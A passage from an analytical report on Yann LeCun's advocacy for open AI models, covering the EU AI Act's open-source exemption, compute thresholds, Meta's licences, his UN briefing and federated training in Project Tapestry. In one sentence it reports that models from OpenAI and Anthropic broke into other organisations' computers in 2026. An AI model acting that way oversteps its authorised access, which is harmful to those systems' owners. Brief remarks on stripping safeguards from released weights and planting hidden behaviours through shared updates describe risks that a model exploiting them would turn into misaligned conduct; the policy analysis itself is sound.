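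The first reason applies less well to open models. A hospital that has downloaded the weights can examine and retrain the model, though it still won't know what data Meta trained it on. But if the danger comes from misuse, the case for duties on the maker is stronger for open weights, because nobody can recall them. The letters, as The Innovator reports them, do not draw this distinction. LeCun's side could have used the point about access to ask for lighter duties on open models, but O asked for a voluntary code of conduct for all providers.

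The signatories responded to the complaint about small companies by saying the rules would affect fewer than 20 organisations worldwide, each with capital of more than $100 million. Mistral had raised $113 million in June, so it might still have been covered. Marcus also supported a "tiered approach" that would put most of the burden on the largest companies. Spain, which then chaired the Council, was promoting this approach. In a third letter, the president of the research institute Atomium and the director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center asked who would monitor and enforce a voluntary code.

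Parliament refused to give way. Axel Voss, a German member, said it could not accept the three governments' proposal and that even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency, cybersecurity and information sharing. The Commission then offered a compromise that would require makers of especially powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and submit to official monitoring. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with Parliament's demands and thought the talks would probably run into 2024, when an election in June would leave little time to finish the law.

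### The exemption in the December draft

The negotiators needed less time than Meyer feared. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the draft of 6 December, exempts models from most duties if they have a free and open-source licence and their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. These developers would no longer have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They would still need a policy for respecting copyright and a public summary of their training data, both of which the final law also requires.

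The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the negotiators presumed of any model trained with a very large amount of compute. The maker of such a model would have to evaluate it, test it against attackers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to an explanatory recital, systemic risk depends partly on "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails". The draft therefore included both the exemption and the case that Seger and others had made against open weights. The exemption's wording was also unsettled, and the draft contained two versions with a note that one would replace the other.

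Reuters saw a leaked proposal the next morning. In *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported the exemption and named Mistral and Aleph Alpha as European companies in the open-source field that had criticised the rules. They wrote that the Act would still cover high-risk and banned uses, but they did not mention the limit for systemic risk, so the exemption looked broader than it was.

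### Whether the rules were "added late"

After the deal, LeCun celebrated a Washington Post report that the law gave broad exemptions to open-source models, which could help Meta as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In another post, he complained about the rules on foundation models, describing them as "Added late in the text". In *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, Marcus (2023) called this "a flagrant lie" intended to make the regulation of foundation models look like a last-minute trick, and said that such models were first mentioned in mid-May 2022, by the French government.

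The dated drafts mostly support Marcus. France proposed duties for general-purpose systems 19 months before the deal, and the Council adopted a version of them a year before it. In May 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) publicly discussed the Slovenian article and France's plans to change it. Parliament's committees were working on a definition of foundation models by April 2023. LeCun signed a letter against Parliament's rules that June, more than five months before he described them as late.

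LeCun's claim is easier to defend if he meant only that negotiators had started with uses and later added rules for models as such. That change was real, and O had said the same to Reuters in June. The Commission's proposal contained no duties for general models, and Parliament's separate regime for foundation models appeared about two years into a 32-month process. The French draft also differed from Parliament's regime. It covered "general purpose AI systems", a category broad enough to include image recognition and translation software, but only if they could serve a high-risk use, a condition that Parliament dropped.

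The two-tier system, with extra duties for models above a threshold of training compute, was added in the final weeks. But negotiators were then replacing Parliament's stricter rules with milder ones, and they added the open-source exemption for models in the same weeks. LeCun celebrated that exemption, so he could hardly object to other changes just because they came late.

Marcus made mistakes too. Slovenia was the first to mention general-purpose AI, in November 2021, six months before the date he gave, though it did so to keep such systems out of the Act. He also treated "foundation models" and "general purpose AI" as synonyms, which hides the change that LeCun may have had in mind. "Added late" was a misleading description of rules that governments had debated since 2022, but the drafts can't show that its author knew it was false, and Marcus had no good evidence that it was a lie.

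### How much LeCun contributed to the outcome

LeCun had wanted no regulation of research and development, but the Act came to regulate the most capable models whether or not anyone had built a product on them. The three governments, which had proposed self-regulation for all foundation models, did not get their way either. The December draft most resembles what the six open-source organisations had requested in July, which was basic duties on every model and heavier ones above a threshold. Open Future had suggested two levels in May. The negotiators went further than the six had asked by exempting open models from the documentation duties that the organisations had accepted in their July paper.

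The Act's resemblance to LeCun's position does not prove that he influenced it. Parliament had written an exemption for open-source components by May 2023, before LeCun signed the executives' letter, so the letter cannot have been the source of the idea. The exemption was extended to foundation models between June and December, after three large member states had threatened the whole agreement. In the fuller version of Reuters' story, Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo reported that these states had earlier pushed for self-regulation "in an apparent effort to support local startups".

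The three governments probably had the most influence, because they had votes in the Council and could hold up the law. Mistral had more direct access to one of them than LeCun did, through a former minister who lobbied for it while sitting on a government committee. It also offered the prospect of a French company that might compete with OpenAI, which Meta could not. LeCun's scientific reputation helped O and Mensch present their case as more than a start-up's self-interest. Having a Turing Award winner on their side also made it harder for Bengio and Hinton to speak for the whole field. Even without him, though, France and Germany would have had the same companies to protect.

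The trilogues took place behind closed doors, and it is not clear from the draft of 6 December who proposed the exemption for open models or why. The drafts, letters and press reports of those months contain no record of LeCun meeting the negotiators or supplying any wording. They also do not show what he told French ministers or the other members of Borne's committee about the Act.

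## What EU law requires of those who release open models

LeCun later accused Europe of trying to make open models illegal, in a speech described in the next section. The obvious law to check this claim against is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Its requirements for a developer who publishes a model's weights depend mainly on the wording of the licence and the amount of computation used in training.

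The Act's articles leave several terms vague. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how the Commission understands them. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, so a developer who ignored its reading would be taking a risk.

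### Whether the Act applies to published weights

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots, and for the general-purpose models inside them. Article 2(12), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, excludes systems released under free and open-source licences. The exclusion does not apply if the system is high-risk, banned under Article 5, or covered by Article 50, which requires, for example, that a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by another law firm, calls the exclusion "surprisingly limited". The exclusion also covers only systems, so a company that publishes only a model's weights has to look at the separate chapter on models.

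That chapter applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's rough test is whether training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes this test but can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, is outside the chapter.

The Act also exempts models that a developer uses for research before putting them on the market. LeCun had treated open release as part of research, but under the Act this exemption ends when the model is published. The Commission counts the first upload to a public repository as putting a model on the market, even if the download is free, and it holds the developer responsible rather than the website. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, which may exclude some university groups and volunteers but would not exclude Meta. Meta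 would be covered even though it is based in California, because the rules apply to anyone who supplies a model in the EU.

### The duties that an open-source licence removes

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a developer whose model falls under the chapter to prepare technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply if the licence is free and open-source and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Article 54 similarly excuses open-source developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. None of these exemptions apply if the model poses systemic risk.

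| Duty | Article | Model without a qualifying licence | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, which the authorities may request | 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
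| Representative in the EU, for developers outside it | 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, reduction of risks, incident reports and security | 55 | No | No | Yes |

The two documentation duties covered by the exemption involve substantial work. One requires developers to keep an up-to-date file for the authorities on how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The exemption exists because outsiders can already learn a good deal from the weights and the published information.

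Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about that data. Meta, for example, published Llama 2's weights without listing the sources of its training data. EU copyright law lets rights holders refuse to have their works mined for data, and the policy must explain how the developer finds and respects those refusals. The summary must follow a template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

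People who adapt an open model have much lighter duties. The European Commission treats them as providers of a new model only if the change is significant, which it suggests means using more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 2's largest version, that would be about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach this level, and anyone who does reach it needs to document only what they changed. The team that adapted Llama 2 to India's languages, one of LeCun's favourite examples, could therefore very probably have offered its version in Europe without any of the duties in the table, although a product built on it might fall under the rules for AI systems.

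### Whether Llama's licence counts as open source

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The first LLaMA, with its non-commercial licence, would have failed. The guidelines list four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on passing on the model or its components;
- a need for additional permission once the number of users exceeds some level;
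- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The third example closely matches the 700-million-user limit in Meta's licence. The Commission does not name Meta, but Llama 2's licence seems unlikely to qualify. Its ban on using Llama 2 to improve competing models is a second obstacle, because the Commission accepts hardly any restrictions on use beyond requirements to credit the author and share derivatives on similar terms. Meta removed that ban from Llama 3.1 onwards but kept the user limit.

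Meta's policy against certain uses is less clear-cut. A developer may forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular groups. A ban on using a model to attack power grids would surely qualify. Meta's ban on using its models to operate critical infrastructure might qualify too, though a grid operator could call it excessive.

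The Commission is more lenient about restrictions on use than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition allows none by field of use. Unlike the Initiative, it also does not require developers to release the training code or a detailed account of the data. A model could therefore meet the Commission's criteria but not the Initiative's.

Charging for the model also disqualifies it. The Commission counts a developer as charging if the licence is free for academics but not for companies, or if the model is available only on the developer's own site to people who pay or look at advertisements. A developer may still sell optional support or a premium version.

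Meta could probably obtain the exemption for its smaller models by changing a few clauses in their license. Dropping the limit on users would not hurt the researchers and start-ups that LeCun said he wanted to help. Meta has kept the limit, so it has the same documentation duties as the maker of a closed model.

### The training-compute test

An open licence does not exempt a model from the documentation requirements if the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses such a risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still contained this figure on 27 July 2026.

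Developers can estimate the compute of most language models from two numbers. For every token, the program performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is roughly

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Llama 2's largest version has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on two trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure Meta's researchers reported.

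| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, smallest | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Probably not a general-purpose model |
| Llama 2, largest | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | General-purpose model |
| Llama 3.1, middle size | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose model |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

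None of these results is close enough to the systemic-risk threshold for a small error to put a model on the other side of it. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, and even if the real figure for the largest Llama 3.1 were 30% lower, it would still be more than twice the threshold. The Llama 2 that LeCun defended before the Senate used less than a tenth of the threshold amount of compute.

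The threshold affects few developers. In answers to common questions, the European Commission estimated that a training run that reaches it costs tens of millions of euros, and said that a handful of companies were making such models. The number of companies will probably grow as computation gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises the threshold, which Article 51 requires it to do when necessary to keep up with the technology.

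Compute is a crude measure of a model's danger. The European Commission counts the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, including examples the developer discards. But a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one doesn't have to count the computation that went into the large one, so a fairly capable model can stay under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk based on other criteria.

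A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is not among the most advanced. This standard rises over time, so Meta would have a much stronger case for the largest Llama 3.1 model now than in 2024. The developer has to supply the evidence and can't rely on the model's safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. That view is sensible for open weights, since users can remove the safeguards.

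### What a developer owes above the threshold

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Recital 104*, an explanatory paragraph reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that transparency and an open-source licence do not by themselves exempt a model from these obligations.

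These duties do not forbid the developer from publishing the weights. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice, which describes one way of meeting the duties, maintain their security measures until they publish a model's weights or securely delete them. The code's drafters evidently expected companies to publish some of these models.

Publishing a model makes these duties harder to meet. The Commission expects developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including after release, but Meta could not change or monitor copies that others had downloaded. It would therefore have to do most of the work before release, and test what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. Seger and colleagues had asked for much the same in 2023.

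Fine-tuning by others adds to this burden. The Commission holds those who make major changes to a model responsible for them, on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee such changes. This seems to leave the original developer responsible for minor changes. Removing a model's refusals is a minor change by that standard, since researchers did it to Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

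### Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice

The code of practice came out on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Eight days later Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as writing, "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." He complained that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and, according to LatestLY's *Meta Refuses To Sign EU's AI Code of Practice*, that its measures went far beyond the Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

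Meta's refusal to sign the code was not itself a breach of the Act, but Meta was still bound by it. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and it can expect more requests for information. If the code went beyond the Act, as Kaplan claimed, Meta could comply with the Act without accepting the extra requirements.

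Unlike Meta, OpenAI said it would sign the code, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. So did Mistral, which publishes open models and had recently joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act. Mistral's signature is fairly good evidence that a developer of open models could work under the code, although as a European company it had more reason than Meta to stay on good terms with the Commission.

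### Meta's restrictions on European users

By then Meta had withheld some models from Europeans. Under the terms of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there have no rights to the versions that process images. People in Europe may still use products that contain these models. Meta attached the same restriction to Llama 4 in 2025. European start-ups had fewer rights to these "open" models than American start-ups did. LeCun had warned about this kind of dependence on a distant company.

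This suggests that European privacy law, more than the AI Act, deters open release. Meta's disputes with European regulators in 2024 were about privacy, especially training on what Europeans had posted on Facebook and Instagram. In July 2024, when the AI Act's text was already final, Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model, which processes only text, without excluding Europeans. Its training compute was nearly four times the Act's systemic-risk threshold, so if the Act had been the main obstacle, Meta would have had good reason to withhold it. However, the Act's duties for models were still a year away, so the release does not show that Meta was comfortable with them.

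The restriction would not necessarily remove Meta's duties under the Act. A developer is not responsible for a model if it clearly excludes all distribution and use of the model in the EU, including in other companies' products. Whoever then brings a product containing the model to Europe becomes the model's provider. Meta allows Europeans to use other companies' products that contain its models, so it probably remains responsible for those models. The restriction is another reason Llama's licence fails the open-source test, which requires that anyone be able to obtain the model.

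PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Warn Europe Risks Falling Behind Due to Complex AI Regulations* (2024) reported that in August 2024 Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, the chief executive of Spotify, publicly warned that complicated and fragmented rules on open-source AI could hold Europe back. In September Zuckerberg and 48 other technologists, academics and executives signed an open letter. According to RTÉ's *Tech companies warn over EU AI regulation*, they wrote that Europe must not miss the benefits of "responsibly built open AI technologies" and asked for clear decisions "under EU data regulations".

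LeCun may or may not have signed the letter, but it would give little support to his charge either way. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the letter's main complaint as the "huge uncertainty" caused by data protection authorities' interventions. That uncertainty affects closed models as much as open ones. In *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, Meyer (2024) reported that even Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who has fought Meta over privacy for years, agreed that consistency was needed. But a regulator could meet that need by consistently refusing what Meta wanted.

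### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks or take a model off the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They include Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, so the Act has not yet required Meta to do anything about them. Meta will not have to retrain these models, but it will have to explain any gaps in what it can disclose about their training data.

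The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says these requests concerned incidents that summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered those incidents.

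A Commission spokesman had already warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This power is much weaker against an open model, because it would not reach copies already downloaded. Open models should be easier to evaluate, though. The Commission's implementing rules require its evaluators to specify what access they need to a model, and if the weights are public, they can download them. That may help the small unit that evaluates models, which had 36 staff by the count in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

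The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force in July 2026 and hardly changed the duties of those who publish models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, the largest of which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Others gave mid-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had, and gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Orrick lists no change to the open-source exemption, the copyright and summary duties or the compute threshold. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendments "more cosmetic than real", though her criticism was mainly about high-risk systems.

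One amendment could make some open releases unlawful. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child abuse. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and any system that can foreseeably produce such images because it lacks reasonable and effective safeguards. Article 2(12) doesn't exempt open releases from practices that Article 5 bans. A court might well decide that a filter isn't effective if users can easily switch it off, as they could with the first version of Stable Diffusion. A developer who publishes only weights could argue that a model is not a system. The ban also applies to closed systems, and Parliament and the Council adopted it long after LeCun made his charge.

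### Whether Europe was making open models illegal

Taken literally, the charge is false, because the Act does not ban publishing weights. It requires less of open-source developers than of closed ones below the systemic-risk threshold, and above it, both have the same duties. Even Parliament's stricter text of June 2023 would have let developers publish open foundation models if they met certain conditions.

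LeCun could more fairly have said that the Act discourages companies from publishing their best models. A company that gives a model away earns nothing directly from each copy, but it risks the same fine as one that charges. A fine of 3% of Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion would be nearly $5 billion. The company must also show that it has reduced risks in copies it can no longer control. Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify a test result that would be enough to show this, so its lawyers may advise it to keep the weights private. If many companies did so, Europe would have few of the strongest open models, even though no law banned them.

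This argument has some merit, because the duty to reduce risks throughout a model's life is harder to meet after publication. But the critics want more evidence of safety before release for the same reason, that a published model is hard to correct. Whether the extra burden is a fault in the law therefore depends on how dangerous such models are. LeCun is also in a weak position to object to the testing, because the executives' letter he signed in June 2023 asked for it.

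Smaller developers have a different complaint. The French consultancy inno3, which specialises in open source, calls the exclusion of open AI from the Act "largely formal", because developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These duties take up a larger share of a volunteer group's resources than of Meta's, and copyright holders can use the summary to work out whom to sue. The duties are still far lighter than those in Parliament's Article 28b would have been. They apply equally to closed models, but not to most people who only fine-tune someone else's weights.

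LeCun's word would be accurate if the Commission ever stopped a company from publishing a particular model on the ground that nobody could control the copies. Article 93 seems to give the Commission that power. The requests Virkkunen described in October concerned what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done while the companies still controlled them.

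## From the UN Security Council to the Paris summit

LeCun spent most of 2023 and 2024 asking governments not to restrict open models. On 19 December 2024 he also asked the UN Security Council for an international programme in which governments and companies would provide supercomputers in several parts of the world, collect cultural material in every language, and train one free model together. The programme would require much more of governments than his earlier request, because a state can leave open models unrestricted without spending money or cooperating with its rivals.

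### The briefing of 19 December 2024

The United States held the Council's presidency that month. The day before the meeting, Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, summarised the American concept note in *Artificial Intelligence*. The note's questions included how states could reduce the risks of AI without creating a patchwork of rules that hampered innovation and kept developing countries from the benefits. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, chaired the meeting and invited LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, to speak as outside experts.

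According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024), LeCun repeated his usual premise that people will get most of their information through AI assistants. He said these assistants had to be numerous and diverse enough to represent all cultures. To achieve this, foundation models "must be free and open source", and developers must train them "in a collaborative and distributed fashion" in data centres around the world.

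The second condition would let countries that could only fine-tune Llama help choose the training data. If India, Senegal and France all contributed material to the base model, each could start from a model already trained on its languages and history.

LeCun ended by proposing two initiatives for international cooperation. The first was to collect the cultural material, provide the supercomputers and work out how to train "a free and open universal foundation model" across them. The second was to unify regulation so that it did not hinder open-source foundation models. This addressed the American worry about a patchwork of rules, but uniformly strict rules would also have done so, and LeCun wanted common rules only if they were permissive.

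LeCun's main evidence was Meta's own model, Llama. He said that people had downloaded it 650 million times since mid-2023 and published 85,000 models derived from it, "all" of them open source. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person can download a model many times. The derived models remain subject to Llama's licence, so they do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. He told the Council that infrastructure software "always" ends up open source and that the software of mobile networks was entirely so. This overstated the case, and in 2026 he himself made an exception for the iPhone.

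LeCun said foundation models "must go through rigorous testing and red-teaming". He didn't say who would test a model that many countries had trained, or what result would stop its release. He saw no evidence that current AI was a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He said superintelligent systems would probably arrive "over the next decade or two" and would remain under human control.

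LeCun connected this to the Council's work only near the end, arguing that wider knowledge and economic growth help keep the peace. Most of the other speakers were more concerned with autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He did not discuss military uses, and he thought predictions of a flood of AI disinformation had "clearly been overblown".

### How the members replied

None of the 15 members took up open models or joint training in their statements. Guyana's delegate came closest. She urged the Council to consider how to advance various recommendations, "including those proposed at today's meeting", but did not single out LeCun's.

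Several members shared his diagnosis. Ecuador's foreign minister feared that AI would concentrate power, and Malta's delegate mentioned monopolies. Algeria's delegate said that the gap between rich and poor countries in AI was about "sovereignty itself", and China's delegate said the technology was "not a cake to be divided among a small group". Russia's delegate wanted algorithms to be "understandable, open and unbiased" and to respect each civilisation's traditions. This is close to LeCun's language, but by "open" the delegate seems to have meant that people should be able to see how a system works.

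But the members proposed other remedies. Guyana and Sierra Leone supported a global AI fund for developing countries, Mozambique and Malta asked for technology transfers, and Britain mentioned the £58 million it had given for AI research in six African countries. These measures could all help poorer countries whether or not the best models were open.

Li's proposal was the most similar to LeCun's. She wanted a multilateral research institute with hubs in many countries that pooled their resources. But her institute would also set global norms for developing AI responsibly, while LeCun wanted governments to contribute to a model and avoid rules that would hinder it.

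Ecuador's minister also warned that terrorists and criminals could get hold of AI, and South Korea's delegate worried about North Korea's use of it. Neither speaker linked these fears to open release, although a model that anyone may download cannot be kept from any of them.

The Council was also an odd place to take the proposal. It deals with threats to peace and has no budget for computers, and Russia argued that it was the wrong body to discuss AI at all. In a June 2026 speech at the UN, transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun said that his message to the Council "didn't go very far". He had also tried to persuade the leaders of Meta, which he had praised to the Council for its openness, to play an important part in the joint model, but "that didn't quite fly".

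### Training one model in many places

Developers usually train a large model in one place. Thousands of processors each work on different text, and after every batch they combine their adjustments so that all of them keep the same weights. In LeCun's scheme, regions would train separate copies on their own data and exchange only the weights, which he calls parameter vectors. A basic version works like this:

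1. A coordinator sends the current weights to every site.
2. Each site trains its copy on local data for, say, 500 batches.
3. Each site sends back the changes in its weights.
4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually counting sites with more data more heavily, and adds the average to the shared weights.
5. The sites start again from the new version.

Suppose one of the weights is 0.50. Training in India raises it to 0.56, and training in Australia lowers it to 0.48. If the sites count equally, the average of the two changes, +0.06 and −0.02, is +0.02, so the new shared weight is 0.52. If India had three times as much data, the new weight would be 0.54. The coordinator does the same for billions of weights. AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* traces this method, known as federated learning, to a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues.

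The method is practical over long distances because it merges the copies only occasionally. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which take almost two minutes to send at ten gigabits per second. Llama 2's training took about 500,000 batches, so sending the full weights after each one would take about 21 months. Sending them every 500 batches would take about 31 hours. But the copies drift apart between merges because they learn from different texts, and the average of two very different sets of weights may be worse than either.

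The method keeps documents at each site, but their contents can still leak. A model can memorise passages from its training data, and someone who receives a site's update may be able to infer some of the data that produced it. The technical website of the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the 2026 attempt to build such a model, lists several possible protections. One is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to hide its remaining influence. This usually makes the model somewhat worse. Another is secure aggregation, which lets the coordinator see the sum of the sites' updates but not the individual updates.

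A hostile or careless participant could send an update that damages the shared model or plants a hidden behaviour in it, so someone has to inspect the updates. The project's engineers want to review each contribution and reverse it if necessary, but secure aggregation makes that difficult because they can see only the total.

OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2026 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which the weights are sent into a secure computing enclave and trained there on national data. This protects the raw data in much the same way, but the updated weights still leave the country.

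### Who would pay and who would decide

LeCun told his UN audience in 2026 that people "will just use the best system that's around". By that reasoning, a joint model that was good but not the best would do little to weaken the leading companies' control. It would have to compete with models on which single firms spend enormous sums. Richardson (2026) reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* that LeCun hopes computing will become much cheaper, as fibre-optic cable did after the dot-com crash. That might happen, but it would also make training cheaper for the companies.

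A free model also gives governments a reason to let others pay. If India and France train it and publish the weights, a country that contributed nothing can download the same file. Contributors would get a say in the training data and a model that works better in their languages, which might be enough to persuade some governments to contribute. Governments have shared the cost of scientific projects before, but those projects did not usually produce something that military rivals could copy as soon as it was finished.

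The participants would also have to agree on what the model learned. Two countries with opposing accounts of a war could both contribute their textbooks, and the coordinator would average the results. Fine-tuning could restore each side's version, but somebody would still have to choose the common starting point. If a country later wanted to withdraw its material, the others would have to find and undo its effect on weights that every later round of training had built on. They could do nothing about copies already published.

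### Project Tapestry, the attempt of 2026

LeCun became chief science adviser to the AI Alliance in April 2026, after leaving Meta. IBM and Meta launched the non-profit coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 200 member organisations. The alliance announced Project Tapestry the same month LeCun became adviser. It said its long-term aim was an open global base model that draws on more expertise, computing power and knowledge than any one organisation has.

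LeCun explains the need for the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry on the project's main page, where he says of open-weight models, "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." This qualifies his earlier praise of Llama. Seger and colleagues had made a similar objection to open release in 2023.

About 30 researchers and institutional partners planned Project Tapestry in Paris on 7 and 8 May. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) names four obstacles: data, computing power, funding, and people and governance. The planners chose a design with one shared base model and many "sovereign" versions that their owners control. Contributors could share data openly, let the consortium train on it without passing it on, keep it on their own machines and send back only model updates, or use it only for their own version.

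The first results came on 1 September. Sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, and when one site dropped out, the others kept going. By the project's own account, several things went less well:

- When the engineers halved the number of merges but kept the total training the same, the result was about a third worse.
- The Indian site had more processors and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished early and merged only a couple of its partner's updates.
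- Further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

The first two are engineering problems that more experiments may solve. The third is more serious for LeCun's argument, because he expects local training to produce assistants that reflect local values. If the training changes only a model's answers to survey questions, users in different countries will still get much the same assistant. This was one early experiment, and closing the gap is one of the project's next tasks.

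The trial was far from the model LeCun described to the Security Council. The engineers plan to start from an existing open-weight model, so for now the project depends on a developer's decision to publish its weights. LeCun was gloomy about the choice of developers that summer. "They're all Chinese," he said of the credible providers of open platforms, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. The consortium hopes to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It will attempt a frontier-scale model in the summer of 2027 at the earliest, if it has enough data, computing power and money.

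Governments have begun to take some part. The AI Alliance announced in June that BharatGen, India's publicly funded model project, would anchor the country's role, and in October it reported wider collaborations with India and Vietnam. LeCun calls Tapestry "a test of whether frontier AI can be built as open infrastructure". So far, it has shown that a few institutions can train small models together, but not whether many governments would pay for a large one.

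### LeCun in Paris, February 2025

Seven weeks after the Security Council briefing, LeCun had a more sympathetic audience in Paris, where France and India held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, after two days of scientific talks on 6 and 7 February. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that more than 3,800 people attended the talks and that a majority of the scientists favoured open-source AI, to keep a few large technology companies from gaining too much power. The institute hosted the talks and gives no count of how many scientists held this view, but LeCun's warning about a handful of companies was clearly not unusual there.

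LeCun gained new evidence for his case on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and let anyone download the weights. The French international relations institute Ifri (2025) judged R1 the leading open model, ahead of Llama 3, and a direct competitor to OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many commentators concluded that China was overtaking the United States. LeCun wrote in a widely shared post that they had misread the event, and that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. DeepSeek had built on open work, including Meta's Llama and its programming library PyTorch, and published its own work for others to use. LeCun used the example again in Paris.

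R1 supports part of his case, because it showed that an open model could come close to the best closed ones and that a company outside Silicon Valley could make it. But "overtaking" is a stronger claim than Ifri made. A single company, rather than an international consortium, trained R1 and did not publish the training data, so R1 is better evidence for open weights than for joint training.

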